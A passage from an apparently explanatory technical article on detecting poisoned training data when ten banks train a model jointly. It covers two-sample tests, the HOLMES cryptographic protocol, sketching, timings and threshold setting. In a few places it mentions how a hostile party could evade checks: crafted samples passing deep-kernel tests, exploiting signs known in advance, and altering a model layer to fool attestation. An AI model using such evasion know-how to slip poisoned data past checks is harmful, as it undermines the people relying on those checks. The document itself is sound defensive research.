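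The amount of computation is another difficulty. Comparing one file with the other nine involves 200,000 records, or about 20 billion pairs. Randomly sampling 2,000 records from each side reduces this to 8 million pairs but loses some power. Gretton and colleagues also give a version whose running time grows in proportion to the number of records, but it needs more data to reach the same power.

#### Learned features

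A plain Gaussian kernel is poor at comparing complex data. Gao and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that it failed to distinguish small colour photographs from copies with slight adversarial changes to the pixels. A Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth did much better. So did kernels that used a neural network, including Gao and colleagues' own, which compares images by the features that a trained image classifier extracts.

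Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, write the general form of such a *deep kernel* as:

k(x, y) = [(1 − γ) · g(φ(x), φ(y)) + γ] · q(x, y)

Here φ is the network that extracts the features, g and q are Gaussian kernels, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The γ term keeps the raw records in the comparison, so a difference that is lost in the features can still affect the result. The tester trains the kernel on one part of the data and runs the test on another. Otherwise, the kernel would fit chance differences and the tester would mistake them for real ones. Xu and colleagues also show that an attacker can craft samples that get past such tests.

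A neural network is probably unnecessary for five columns of bank data. Learned features matter more when the parties contribute scans, photographs or text, because the distance between raw values is then a poor measure of similarity in meaning.

### Training a classifier to tell the files apart

If a classifier can tell a bank's records from the reference's, the two distributions differ. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the underlying idea back to the 1950s and 1960s. In the version by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, the tester labels records from one dataset 0 and records from the other 1, shuffles them, and trains a classifier on one part. The test statistic is the classifier's accuracy on the n records held back. If the distributions are the same, nothing beats guessing, and the accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). At the 0.05 level, the test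 therefore rejects when:

accuracy > ½ + 1.645 / (2√n)

With 20,000 held-back records, the limit is 50.6%.

The best accuracy a classifier can achieve in telling apart two equally large datasets is ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between them. For the age and income tables, TV is 0.30, so the best accuracy is 65%. A classifier reaches it by labelling every young customer with a high income and every old customer with a low income "suspect". If the tester holds back half of the 2,000 records to measure accuracy, the test rejects above 52.6%, which this classifier easily exceeds.

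The test can detect the difference between the two tables only if its classifier can learn how age and income combine differently in each. A logistic regression on age and income, with no term for their combination, has an expected accuracy of 50% because each feature has the same average in both tables, so the suspect table passes. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used nearest neighbours and a neural network with 20 hidden units, both of which can represent combinations.

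One experiment tested whether papers from different subject areas of a machine learning conference could be told apart. The neural network test detected a difference every time for all five pairs of subjects. An MMD test using all pairs of records had a power between 0.88 and 1, while the faster linear version ranged from 0.24 to 0.97. The inventors of the neural network test reported these figures, and on their second task, telling positive from negative facial expressions, the full MMD test did just as well as theirs.

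The ten banks would have to correct for the difference in size between each file and the pool. With 20,000 records in one file and 180,000 in the pool, a classifier that labels every record "pool" is right 90% of the time. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) shows that the classifier must be adjusted when the sizes are unequal. The banks could also draw just 20,000 records from the pool.

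In a classifier test, the records used to train the classifier cannot be used for testing. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small datasets for this reason, and adds that counting only right and wrong answers reduces power. A variant in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) compares the average scores that the classifier gives to the two datasets, so a confident answer counts for more than a marginal one.

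In return, the result is easy to interpret, since a bank's managers will understand an accuracy of 65% more easily than an MMD² of 0.09. The scores also rank the records, so anyone allowed to see the records can start with those that look least like the reference.

### What to compare the file with

All these tests measure a distance from a reference, so a bad reference makes a good test misleading.

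Public statistics are the hardest for a party to tamper with, though a hostile bank can prepare for a comparison with them. Chang and colleagues suggest comparing customers' ages with the national census. But a bank's customers are not a cross-section of the population, and a census cannot expose altered labels because it does not record whether someone accepted a telephone offer. Chang and colleagues also suggest checking that customers of different backgrounds appear in balanced numbers, but this serves a different purpose from detecting poisoning, since an honest bank may well have an unbalanced clientele.

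A trusted sample can include the outcome. The banks might pay an auditor to check 2,000 customers against signed contracts. A sample of that size will leave many cells empty, and it has sampling error, so the banks should use the two-sample formulas. Chance differences in the reference can mislead the test. In Chang and colleagues' experiment on the telemarketing data, when the honest half happened to have the higher mean, increasing the attacker's values at first made the two halves look more alike. A hostile bank can also poison a trusted sample at the source. If the auditor draws 200 customers from each bank's own list, the hostile bank decides which customers are on its list.

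The pool of the other nine files is large, current and complete, but it contains the hostile bank's file whenever the banks test an honest one. Suppose the nine honest files have the proportions of the honest age and income table, and the hostile file has 25% in each cell. The hostile bank's χ² against the nine honest files is 11,250. An honest bank is compared with a pool in which one file in nine is poisoned. If the test treats the pool's proportions as exact, the honest bank's χ² is 124, far above the limit of 7.81. All ten banks then fail, and only the size of the statistic distinguishes the hostile bank from the others.

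Collusion makes this worse. If five of the ten banks submit the same poisoned distribution, honest and hostile files are equally far from their pools. If six do, the honest banks look like the outliers.

No reference avoids all these problems, but their weaknesses differ, so the banks could use several. They could compare the features with public figures, and compare the joint distribution of features and outcome with both an audited sample and the pool. If a file agreed with the pool but not with the audited sample, the banks would have reason to check both the file and the pool.

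### Matching the test to the data

| Data | Suitable test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One numerical feature, average only | t-test, or z-test if the variances are known | Any change that preserves the mean |
| One numerical feature, roughly normal | F-test alongside the t-test | Changes of shape that preserve mean and variance |
| One categorical or bucketed feature | One-feature Pearson χ² | Changed relationships between features, and changes inside a bucket |
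| A few categorical features and the outcome, with expected counts of five or more | Multi-feature Pearson χ² | Changes inside merged cells |
| Many categorical features, with sparse cells | Unnormalised χ² with a simulated or permuted threshold | Changes confined to small groups |
| Several numerical or mixed features and the outcome | MMD with a multiplicative kernel and a permutation test | Differences that are small at the chosen bandwidth |
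| Images, text or very many features, with labels | Classifier test, or MMD with learned features | Patterns that the trained model fails to pick up |

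## Running the tests without seeing the data

The ten banks have to compute these test statistics from files they cannot read. They could run everything in MPC, but in the kind that Chang and colleagues use, the work grows with the square of the number of parties, or with the cube if each party brings its own list of tests. This is because every multiplication needs a piece of preparatory data for each party, and each extra party brings another file to test.

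HOLMES avoids most of this overhead because nearly all the work in a test concerns one bank's file. A bank can compute its own customers' mean age instantly, then use two-party zero-knowledge proofs to show the other banks that it did so correctly. MPC is needed only for the last step, which combines figures from several banks.

### The order of the steps

1. Each bank loads its file into the MPC as secret shares, which it distributes among the banks.
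2. It loads the file a second time, into the proof system, by sending each of the other nine banks a commitment to every value.
3. The banks announce the tests they want to run.
4. Each bank shows that it loaded the same values both times.
5. Each bank proves its statistics to every other bank. Different pairs of banks can do this at the same time.
6. If a test involves several banks' data, the banks feed the proven statistics into a small MPC computation, which outputs only pass or fail.

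If a test compares one bank's file with a public reference, the proof also covers the comparison, and the last step is unnecessary. Once every test has passed, training begins on the shares from the first step. A hostile bank can still halt the process by refusing to continue.

### Why the banks load their files first

Suppose the banks announced before loading that each file's mean age had to be close to 50. A hostile bank whose poisoned file averages 53 could lower the ages in some of its other records until the file passed. But once it has sent its shares and commitments, it can no longer change the file. It might pretend that its network had failed and ask to start again, but HOLMES requires it to use the original data in the second run.

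The order matters even more for tests of several features. As explained below, HOLMES uses random signs to compress a table of 37,500 cells into 200 numbers. A bank that knew the signs in advance could look for ways to alter its file that leave all 200 numbers the same. It would have many options, because 200 linear equations in 37,500 unknowns leave at least 37,300 dimensions free. The banks therefore choose the signs after loading their data, using a joint coin-tossing protocol that no single bank can control.

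Loading first does not help against poisoned data that closely resembles honest data, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge as an open problem.

### Matching the two copies

Because each bank loads its file twice, it could put an honest file into the proof system and a poisoned one into the training. HOLMES prevents this by comparing a random combination of all the values. The bank first loads a random number m in both places. The banks then toss coins to pick a random number β, and compute:

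ρ = m + x₁β + x₂β² + … + x_Nβᴺ

Here x₁ to x_N are the values in the file, and the calculation is modulo a large prime. The MPC reveals ρ, and the bank proves that its committed values give the same number. The others learn nothing about the file from ρ, because m hides the rest of the sum.

In a small example, the ages are 47, 62 and 35, with m = 80, β = 3 and remainders modulo 101. The sum is 80 + 141 + 558 + 945 = 1,724, which leaves a remainder of 7. If the bank had committed to 48 instead of 62, the remainder would be 83, and the check would fail.

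Two copies that differ anywhere give the same sum for at most N values of β, by the same polynomial argument as in Prio. Each of the ten banks has 100,000 values in its five columns, and the prime in HOLMES is about 2⁶², so a bank with mismatched copies would escape detection with a probability of at most about 2 in 100 trillion. The check takes little computation because it only adds hidden values and multiplies them by public numbers.

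### Statistics that a bank can prove alone

To prove a mean, the bank supplies the result in hidden form and shows that it fits the total. The protocol works with whole numbers, so the bank multiplies by 100 to keep two decimal places. If its 20,000 customers' ages add up to 1,003,457, it enters 5,017 for a mean of 50.17 and proves:

20,000 × 5,017 ≤ 100 × 1,003,457 < 20,000 × 5,018

This requires two range proofs but no division. The variance follows from the mean and the mean of the squares. For a histogram, the bank encodes each record's bucket the same way as a job code and adds up the rows.

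In a t-test, the MPC then receives the proven means and variances and computes whether t is below the critical value, without revealing the means to anyone. Chang and colleagues found that, with two parties, computing histograms this way was about 5 to 11 times faster than in generic MPC. Computing means and variances was only two to three times faster, presumably because these calculations are mostly additions, which MPC already handles well.

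### Compressing a table with random signs

Histograms become too slow when a table covers several features. The proof must not reveal which cell a customer belongs to, so it has to update every cell for every record, adding 1 to the right cell and 0 to the others. With 37,500 cells and 20,000 records, that takes 750 million updates.

HOLMES replaces the table with a *sketch*, a short list of numbers that shows roughly how far the table is from the reference. Let dⱼ be the difference between the observed and expected counts in cell j. The unnormalised χ² statistic is then the sum of all dⱼ². To estimate it, give each cell a random sign sⱼ, either +1 or −1, and add up the signed differences:

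y = Σⱼ sⱼdⱼ

Squaring this gives:

y² = Σⱼ dⱼ² + (the sum of sᵢsⱼdᵢdⱼ over all pairs of different cells)

The product of two independent random signs is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so every term in the brackets averages zero. The average of y² over all possible signs is therefore exactly the χ² statistic. A single y² may be far from that average, so HOLMES repeats the calculation with r independent sets of signs and divides the total by r:

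(1/r) Σᵥ yᵥ² ≈ Σⱼ dⱼ²

The standard error of this estimate is at most √(2/r) times the statistic, however many cells the table has. With r = 200, as in HOLMES, the bound is 10%. Chang and colleagues likewise report an approximation factor of 1.1 from their experiments.

#### Four cells and three projections

In the example of 1,000 customers grouped by age and income, the expected counts come from the honest table and the observed counts from the suspect one.

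| Group | Expected | Observed | First signs | Second signs | Third signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | 400 | 250 | + | + | − |
| Young, high income | 100 | 250 | + | − | + |
| Old, low income | 100 | 250 | − | + | + |
| Old, high income | 400 | 250 | − | + | + |
| **Signed total, expected** | | | 0 | 800 | 200 |
| **Signed total, observed** | | | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| **Difference** | | | 0 | −300 | 300 |

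The squared differences are 0, 90,000 and 90,000. Their sum divided by 3 is 60,000, while the true statistic is 90,000. The estimate is a third too low, but the critical value for this table is about 1,900, so the suspect table still fails the test.

Four cells have 16 possible sign patterns. Six of them give a difference of 0, eight give 300 or −300, and two give 600 or −600, so the squares average exactly 90,000. However, there is a (6/16)³ chance, or about 5%, that all three projections are 0 and the suspect table passes. With 200 projections, this chance is negligible.

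The bank can keep three running totals instead of building the table. For each young customer with a high income, for example, it adds the signs in the second row, +1, −1 and +1, to the totals. After 1,000 customers, the totals are 0, 500 and 500. In the full version, every record changes 200 totals regardless of its cell, so the pattern of updates does not reveal the cell. The 20,000 records need 4 million updates instead of 750 million.

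The MPC adds up the sketches of all the banks in the test and checks:

Σᵥ (sumᵥ − qᵥ)² ≤ r · T

Here sumᵥ is the signed total of the observed counts, qᵥ is the signed total of the expected counts, and T is the critical value for the full table. Multiplying T by r avoids a division in the MPC.

The sketch's error matters mainly for files close to the threshold, which may pass or fail depending on the signs. When Chang and colleagues gradually corrupted a dataset, the sketched test and the full one began to reject it at about the same point. Like the unnormalised statistic it estimates, the sketch gives little weight to small groups.

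### Getting the signs from square numbers

For 37,500 cells and 200 projections, the banks need 7.5 million signs. A bank calculates each sign from the cell's number and a random key, using a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses. Looking up a customer's signs in a stored list without revealing the cell would require scanning the whole list, which is as slow as the original histogram. The bank also has to prove each calculation, which would take far too many steps with common functions such as SHA-256.

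HOLMES uses the Legendre symbol, which depends on whether a number is a square modulo a prime. Modulo 11, for example, the nonzero squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The function combines the cell's number with the key and returns +1 if the result is a square and −1 if it is not.

Either answer is easy to prove. To show that 5 is a square modulo 11, a bank can supply the root 4, because 4² = 16 leaves a remainder of 5. To show that 6 is not a square, it can use the fact that the product of two non-squares is a square. If everyone knows that 7 is not a square, the bank only has to show that 6 × 7 = 42 is a square, which it is because 42 leaves a remainder of 9 = 3².

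The proof needs only eight inputs or multiplications for each sign. Other functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs output long numbers, so the bank would have to do extra work to extract a single bit. The security of the Legendre function depends on an unproven conjecture that it behaves randomly enough.

### When the reference is private too

The sketch test needs a public reference because every bank calculates the signed totals of the expected counts itself, outside the cryptography, and must know the reference probability of each cell to do so. The critical value also depends on those probabilities.

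A sketch-based test can't use the other nine files as the reference. The MPC could add those nine banks' sketches together and compare the total with the tenth bank's sketch, but the banks would have no critical value for the comparison because the cell probabilities in the pool are secret. The t-test and F-test do not have this problem, since they need only a mean and a variance from each side.

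Andoni, Malkin and Nosatzki (2018), in *Two Party Distribution Testing*, study the case where two parties each hold a private dataset and neither has a public reference. Each party has t records, and each record falls into one of n cells. The parties want to know whether their distributions are identical or differ by a total variation distance of at least ε/2. Their protocol also uses a sketch, but its threshold for the squared distance between the two tables is:

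ε²t²/2n + 2t

The threshold does not depend on the probabilities of individual cells. To make this work, the protocol first splits common cells into several artificial ones so that no single cell dominates the result.

The two parties have to exchange roughly n²/(t²ε⁴) bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of records cuts the communication to about a quarter. More records make identical and different distributions easier to tell apart, so a rougher sketch is enough. Andoni and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better.

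The parties still need a minimum number of records. For 37,500 cells and a total variation distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 9,600 records times an unspecified constant. The secure version multiplies this by a security parameter, so two banks with 20,000 records each would probably have too few for the guarantee to hold.

If the two distributions are identical or at least the chosen distance apart, the secure protocol reveals nothing except the answer. For distances in between, it may reveal up to one additional bit. Distances between honest banks' distributions will usually be in this middle range, because their customers differ somewhat.

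### How long the tests take

Chang and colleagues timed HOLMES on the telemarketing data, with two parties holding 41,188 records each. Each party had a server with 36 processor cores, and a message took 20 milliseconds to travel between the servers and back. Running all the tests on the combined 82,376 records took 29.19 seconds.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Loading the data into the proof system | 0.27 s |
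| Range checks on all 21 columns | 5.40 s |
| Histogram and χ² test on age | 0.76 s |
| χ² test on age, job, marital status and education together | 22.3 s |
| Mean, variance and t-test on call duration | 0.12 s |
| Check that both copies match | under 0.01 s |

Without the sketch, the four-feature test would take on the order of 10⁵ seconds, or more than a day. Chang and colleagues estimate that the sketch makes multi-feature tests up to 10,000 times faster, although they had to extrapolate the times without it from smaller runs.

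The size of the table has almost no effect on the sketch's running time. With 100,000 records per party, the test took 57.3 seconds for 10 cells and 58.5 seconds for 6.25 million. An ordinary histogram is therefore much faster for a single feature with few buckets, such as age, which took 0.76 seconds.

In a group of ten, each bank has to deal with nine others instead of one, so the tests should take about nine times as long. But our banks have only 20,000 records each, so the same tests would take them about two minutes. They could save more time by testing a random subset of the records, chosen after loading. Testing 2,000 of the 20,000 records would take about a tenth of the time, but the smallest detectable difference in means would be about three times as large.

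#### Compared with other cryptographic methods

Chang and colleagues also ran the tests in three other ways. In generic MPC, all the parties compute everything together. In pairwise computation, each pair of parties runs a general-purpose two-party MPC protocol. Spartan is a proof system in which a party produces one proof and sends it to everyone. The times below are for 100,000 records per party. The range check allows an interval of width 256, and the four-feature test has ten buckets per feature and uses the sketch throughout.

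| Method | Range check, 2 parties | Range check, 10 parties | Four-feature test, 2 parties | Four-feature test, 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLMES | 3.4 s | 30.6 s | 58 s | 522 s |
| Pairwise computation | 35.0 s | 145 s | 2,074 s | 6,955 s |
| Generic MPC | 35.0 s | 2,566 s | 2,074 s | 90,982 s |
| Spartan | 30.4 s | 31.5 s | 2,610 s | 2,651 s |

Some of the slowest timings are estimates, because Chang and colleagues extrapolated from smaller datasets when a run would have taken too long or needed too much memory. On the full set of telemarketing tests, HOLMES was between 77 and 264 times faster than generic MPC, and the speedup grew with the number of parties.

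Spartan takes almost the same time for ten parties as for two, because the same proof works for all of them. Chang and colleagues expect it to become faster than HOLMES on this range check at 11 parties. On the four-feature test, each additional party adds about 58 seconds to HOLMES's time, so Spartan would match it somewhere above 45 parties. A variant of Spartan has much shorter proofs, which the other parties can check in one or two seconds, but producing the proof for the four-feature test took nearly six hours.

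### Proofs about a model that someone has already trained

Checking that the tested data matches the training data takes little compute because the banks train the model in the same secure multiparty computation (MPC) that holds the tested data. A bank that trained a model on its own computers could prove that one file was clean and then train on another.

In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) consider a company that wants to convince a customer or regulator that its model's training data had a certain property, such as the right proportion of women. They call this *property attestation*.

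In the cryptographic version, the company splits its data into shares and sends them to two servers that must not collude. The servers check the proportion and then repeat the whole training on the hidden data, so that the customer can compare the result with the company's model. This gives the right answer every time, but repeating the training is slow and requires a lot of communication. Checking the proportion required only 0.01 GB of communication, while training small neural networks required between 229 and 1,438 GB and took between 18 and 35 minutes.

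Their version that takes less computation infers the property from the model itself. The customer trains many models on datasets with known proportions, then trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from the parameters in a model's first layer. On census data, the classifier always recognised models trained on only women or only men, but it did badly in the middle of the range. When the required proportion was 50%, plus or minus ten percentage points, and the rate of wrong acceptances was fixed at 5%, it accepted only 13% of the models that met the requirement.

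A dishonest company could also fool the classifier by slightly altering its model's first layer. Training the classifier on altered models helped, but on the census data it still accepted up to 35% of them for some proportions. Duddu and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two versions, for example by letting a company that the classifier rejects appeal through the cryptographic check.

The ten banks would need something like this in standard federated learning, where each bank trains on its own computers, because a proof about a bank's records would not show that its update came from them. They do not need it if they train in MPC.

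### What the results give away

Each pass or fail reveals one bit about a bank's data. One bit may be harmless, but a curious party can combine the answers to many tests. Chang and colleagues give the example of a medical study in which the average effectiveness of a drug, 0.9, is secret. Another organisation could ask whether the average is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on, until a test passes on the 90th question. If it could ask whether the average is above a chosen value, it could halve the remaining range each time and find the right value among 100 in only seven questions.

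A test can also reveal something about individuals. If a bank fails a check that all its customers are under 100, the other banks learn that its file contains either an error or a customer aged 100 or over.

Chang and colleagues suggest two safeguards. The parties could allow only tests from an approved list, such as a check that the mean age is below 150, which reveals nothing sensitive. They could also limit how often anyone may run a test. Chang and colleagues give no way to measure how much privacy is lost by running a given set of tests, and leave that to future research.

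An approved list makes it harder to keep the tests secret until the data is loaded, because the hostile bank can prepare for every test on it. The banks could reduce this risk by agreeing on a long list and drawing a few tests from it at random after loading. If they allowed 20 results per bank, the other banks would learn at most 20 bits about each file from the tests.

#### Keeping the results secret

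The protocol could also hide the results from everyone. SLVR, the system by Choi and colleagues, does this for model updates in federated learning. Each party splits its update and a small sample of its data into shares and sends them to a group of computing nodes. For every update, the nodes pick a committee of 2m + 1 parties, where m is the number of malicious parties they expect, which guarantees that most of the committee is honest. With one hostile bank among the ten, each committee would have three members.

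The nodes work only on shares. They measure how much each update improves the model's accuracy on each committee member's sample, discard the most extreme scores, and average the rest. They also compare the update's norm with a multiple of the median norm. An update gets a 1 if it passes both checks and a 0 otherwise, and this number also stays in shares. The nodes multiply each update by its hidden 0 or 1 and add up the results, so rejected updates drop out of the sum without anyone learning whose they were.

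This protects an honest bank with unusual customers from a public accusation, but a bank that had shifted its outcome column by mistake would never find out. SLVR also keeps a fixed share of each round's updates, chosen by accuracy score. If the ten banks expected one attacker, SLVR would discard at least one update per round even if all ten were honest.

SLVR makes a stronger trust assumption than HOLMES, because more than half of the computing nodes have to be honest. Its checks also have to run in every round of training. With ten parties and ten sample records from each, the accuracy check for a small image classifier took 13 seconds over a simulated local network and 110 seconds over a simulated long-distance one. For ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, it took 262 and 2,085 seconds. At 2,085 seconds per round, the accuracy checks alone would take about 58 hours over 100 rounds. However,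 Choi and colleagues ran all of this on one laptop, and they point out that much of the work could run in parallel on better hardware.

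## Setting the threshold when honest parties differ

A low threshold catches more poisoned files, but it also rejects files from honest banks, because banks have different customers. To set the threshold for each test, the banks need to know how much data must be altered before the test detects it and how much honest files differ from one another.

### How much corruption the HOLMES tests noticed

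A corruption experiment by Chang and colleagues gives a rough idea of what the tests detect. The χ² tests failed at about 5% corruption, the z-test and t-test at about 10%, and the F-test at about 13%. The simulated attacker held half of the 40,000 values, which had a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 10. Each change added 1 to a value for the z-test and t-test, and either added or subtracted 1 for the F-test and χ² tests. The χ² histogram had 35 buckets, nearly all one unit wide, so each change moved a value into a neighbouring bucket.

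These percentages could be shares of the attacker's 20,000 values or of all 40,000. The artifact appendix by Chang and colleagues, which explains how to reproduce the results, only mentions corrupting up to 30% of "the input dataset". The arithmetic for the z-test favours all 40,000. The standard error of the difference between the two means is:

√(10²/20,000 + 10²/20,000) = 0.1

Raising 4,000 of the attacker's values by 1 increases the attacker's mean by 0.2, or two standard errors, just enough for a two-sided test to reject. Raising only 2,000 values increases the mean by one standard error, and the test would normally pass. If 10% does mean 4,000 values, the attacker had altered a fifth of its own file before the test rejected. A single run can't settle which number is meant, because the two halves differ by chance even before any values are changed.

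The F-test result is harder to explain. If the attacker decides by coin toss whether to move each value up or down, the variance rises from 100 to at most 101, even if every record is changed. F is then at most 1.01, below the rejection threshold of about 1.023. If every changed value instead moves away from the mean, about 2,800 changes are enough for the test to reject. But the one-sided z-test needs about 3,300, so the F-test would usually reject first, whereas in the appendix the z-test does. Chang and colleagues don't explain in the paper or the appendix how they chose the directions, so the 13% is the least reliable of the three figures.

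Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the telemarketing records. They applied the z-test, t-test and F-test to call duration, and the χ² tests to age, job, education and marital status. They plotted the results without stating percentages. The points at which the z-test, t-test and F-test failed depended on the random split.

This corruption resembles a faulty export more than an attack, because nobody chose the changes to get past a test. Chang and colleagues did not train a model on the corrupted data, so the percentages do not measure how much harm an attacker could do before a test failed. They write that HOLMES offers no formal guarantees against adversarial data.

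### How many records a test needs

For a test of one mean, the banks can calculate the power directly. Suppose the hostile bank adds ten years to the ages of some of its customers. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and the other nine files are the reference, the standard error is 0.112 years.

| Customers made ten years older | Shift in the bank's mean age | Chance that the t-test rejects |
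|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 years | 15% |
| 400 | 0.2 years | 43% |
| 600 | 0.3 years | 77% |
| 800 | 0.4 years | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 years | 99% |

To detect half the shift with the same power, every bank would need four times as many records.

For a table of combinations, the number of cells matters too. Canonne (2023), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, surveys the theory of *identity testing*, which asks whether data follow a known reference over D cells or lie at least a total variation distance e away from it. The number of records needed is on the order of:

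√D / e²

For e = 0.05, this gives about 1,300 records for 10 cells and about 77,000 for 37,500 cells, each multiplied by an unspecified constant. A bank with 20,000 records has plenty for the 10-cell table but probably too few for the 37,500-cell table.

The square root comes from counting pairs of records that share a cell. If the reference gives all D cells the same probability, two honest records match with probability 1/D. For records from a distribution at distance e from the reference, the probability is at least (1 + 4e²)/D, so e = 0.05 produces at least 1% more matches on average. A file of 20,000 records contains about 200 million pairs, and with 37,500 cells, an honest file has about 5,333 matches on average. A poisoned file might average only 53 more, which is less than the honest count's standard deviation of 73, so the test can't reliably tell them apart. With 77,460 records,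 an honest file averages about 80,000 matches with a standard deviation of 283, and a poisoned file averages at least 800 more.

By the same formula, 20,000 records are enough to detect a distance of roughly 0.013 with 10 cells and 0.1 with 37,500 cells. A bank has to alter at least 250 records to move its file by 0.013, and at least 2,000 to move it by 0.1. As Canonne explains, processing data can never increase the total variation distance between two distributions. Merging cells is a form of processing that often shrinks the distance, sometimes to zero, so the small table is not always better.

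The formula describes the worst case, in which the reference spreads customers evenly over all the cells. Real customers cluster in common combinations, so the banks could manage with somewhat fewer records. They would need more if the reference were itself a sample, because the requirement then has a second term, D^(2/3)/e^(4/3), which adds about 61,000 records to the 77,000 for the large table.

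### Two hundred tests on honest files

If the banks run 20 tests on each of the ten files at a significance level of 0.05, they should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms even if nobody has poisoned anything. If the tests were independent, an honest bank would have a 64% chance of failing at least one of its 20. Tests on the same file are usually correlated, because an unusual number of pensioners, for example, affects both the age test and the joint test. This correlation leaves the expected number of false alarms at ten but concentrates them in fewer banks.

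The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each uses a level of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the tests' individual chances, so it is at most 5% whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction raises the limit for a two-sided z-test or t-test from 1.96 to 3.66, which reduces power. If the hostile bank makes 800 customers ten years older, the t-test now detects the change 47% of the time instead of 95%. Restoring power doesn't take very many more records, however. For 80% power, a t-test needs about 2.6 times as many at the stricter level. Canonne shows that in general the number of records needs to grow at most in proportion to log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of error, and for some problems only in proportion to the square root of log(1/δ).

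The banks can divide the 5% unequally. Canonne describes a sequence of tests in which the first gets half the permitted error, the second an eighth, the third an eighteenth and so on, so that the total stays within the limit however many tests follow. The banks could similarly give half of each file's permitted error to the joint test that includes the outcome, and share the rest among the other 19 tests.

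Two other corrections keep more power by using the p-values together. *Holm's method* sorts them and compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, rejecting until it reaches one that is too large. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer files. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* finds the largest k such that the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/200, then rejects on the k tests with the smallest p-values. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. This protects an honest bank less, because the bank cares about being accused at all.

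Both methods need to sort the p-values, but HOLMES reveals only whether each test passed. Bonferroni fits HOLMES better because it changes only the critical values.

### An honest bank with slightly older customers

A correction for multiple tests makes honest banks less likely to be flagged by chance, but it doesn't protect those whose data really differ. Suppose one honest bank's customers are on average half a year older than everyone else's. Its z-value is 0.5/0.112, or about 4.5, which is above even the corrected limit of 3.66.

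More data makes an honest bank more likely to fail the test. If every bank brought 5,000 records, the same half-year difference in means would give a z-value of 2.2, and the bank would pass the corrected test most of the time. With 80,000 records each, the z-value would be 8.9. Yet the difference hardly matters for the model, because two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 15 years and means half a year apart have a total variation distance of only 0.013.

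The test is working correctly here, but its null hypothesis is that the bank's customers have exactly the same distribution as the reference, which is false for practically every honest bank. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calls it unrealistic to assume precise knowledge of a distribution, since models are imperfect, measurements are imprecise and datasets are contaminated. It adds that statisticians have long criticised null hypotheses of exact equality.

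### Allowing a margin

The banks can instead test whether a file is *close enough* to the reference. They choose a tolerance margin, the largest distance the test allows, and reject the file only if the data show that it lies beyond that margin.

For a mean, this is easy. If the banks allow a difference of two years in average age, they add an allowance for sampling error to the margin. At the corrected level, the limit is:

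2 + 3.48 × 0.112 = 2.39 years

The multiplier is 3.48 instead of 3.66 because a bank at the upper edge of the margin is at risk of exceeding the limit in only one direction. The bank whose customers are half a year older now passes comfortably.

For a joint distribution, the banks could use the coarser 72-cell table, which includes the outcome. Suppose they have a public reference for it and allow a total variation distance of 0.05. They can use a file's cell proportions to calculate its distance from the reference, but sampling error inflates the result. Even if a file's records come from exactly the reference distribution, its measured distance averages about 0.024.

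A bank at the edge of the margin therefore has an average measured distance of at most about 0.05 + 0.024 = 0.074. If the banks reject above 0.09, they leave another 0.016 for fluctuations. Changing one record changes the measured distance by at most 1/20,000, and from this a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality gives:

P(measured distance exceeds its average by 0.016) ≤ exp(−2 × 20,000 × 0.016²) ≈ 0.00004

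This is well below the corrected level of 0.00025. By the same inequality, a file with a true distance of 0.10 passes the test at most about 2% of the time.

The method fails for the table with 37,500 cells because the sampling error is far larger than the 0.05 margin. If the reference spread customers evenly over the cells, a file of 20,000 records would leave about 59% of them empty, and even an honest bank would have a measured distance of about 0.59.

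### What the margin costs in records

A cleverer statistic than the measured distance helps, but only up to a point. Canonne and colleagues worked out how many records any test needs to distinguish files within a distance e₁ of the reference from files at least e₂ away. Leaving out constants, their method needs:

√D/e₂² + D × max(r, r²), where r = e₁/e₂²

They measure distance as twice the total variation, which changes only the constants. The first term is the number of samples an ordinary identity test needs, and the second is the number added by the margin. For e₁ = 0.05 and e₂ = 0.10, r is 5.

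| Cells | Ordinary test | Added by the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 850 | 1,800 |
| 37,500 | 19,000 | 940,000 |

Canonne and colleagues also prove that no method can reduce the second term by more than a factor of about log D, which is roughly 10 for the larger table. Even if the second term were 10 times smaller, the banks would probably have too few records.

Allowing a margin increases the number of records needed, because the test has to measure how large the difference is rather than just detect that one exists. In a big table, many tiny differences can add up to a large distance even though sampling error hides each one. When the margin is half the distance to be detected, the number of records needed approaches the number needed to learn the whole distribution, which is on the order of D/e².

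Canonne and colleagues found that the number of records the margin requires depends on r = e₁/e₂², not on the ratio e₁/e₂. Telling 0.01 from 0.02 is therefore much harder than telling 0.05 from 0.10, although e₁/e₂ is the same. With 72 cells, the margin requires 1,800 records for 0.05 and 0.10 (r = 5) and 45,000 for 0.01 and 0.02 (r = 25).

Very small margins do not change the order of magnitude of the number of records needed. For e₂ = 0.10, the largest such margin is about 0.03 with 72 cells but only about 0.003 with 37,500, again ignoring constants. This is another reason to merge buckets before the test.

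#### A statistic that forgives one unusual group

The test that Canonne and colleagues propose is a variation on χ². It splits the records from each side into two halves. With Xⱼ and Yⱼ as the two sides' counts in cell j of one half, the statistic is:

Z = Σⱼ ((Xⱼ − Yⱼ)² − Xⱼ − Yⱼ) / fⱼ

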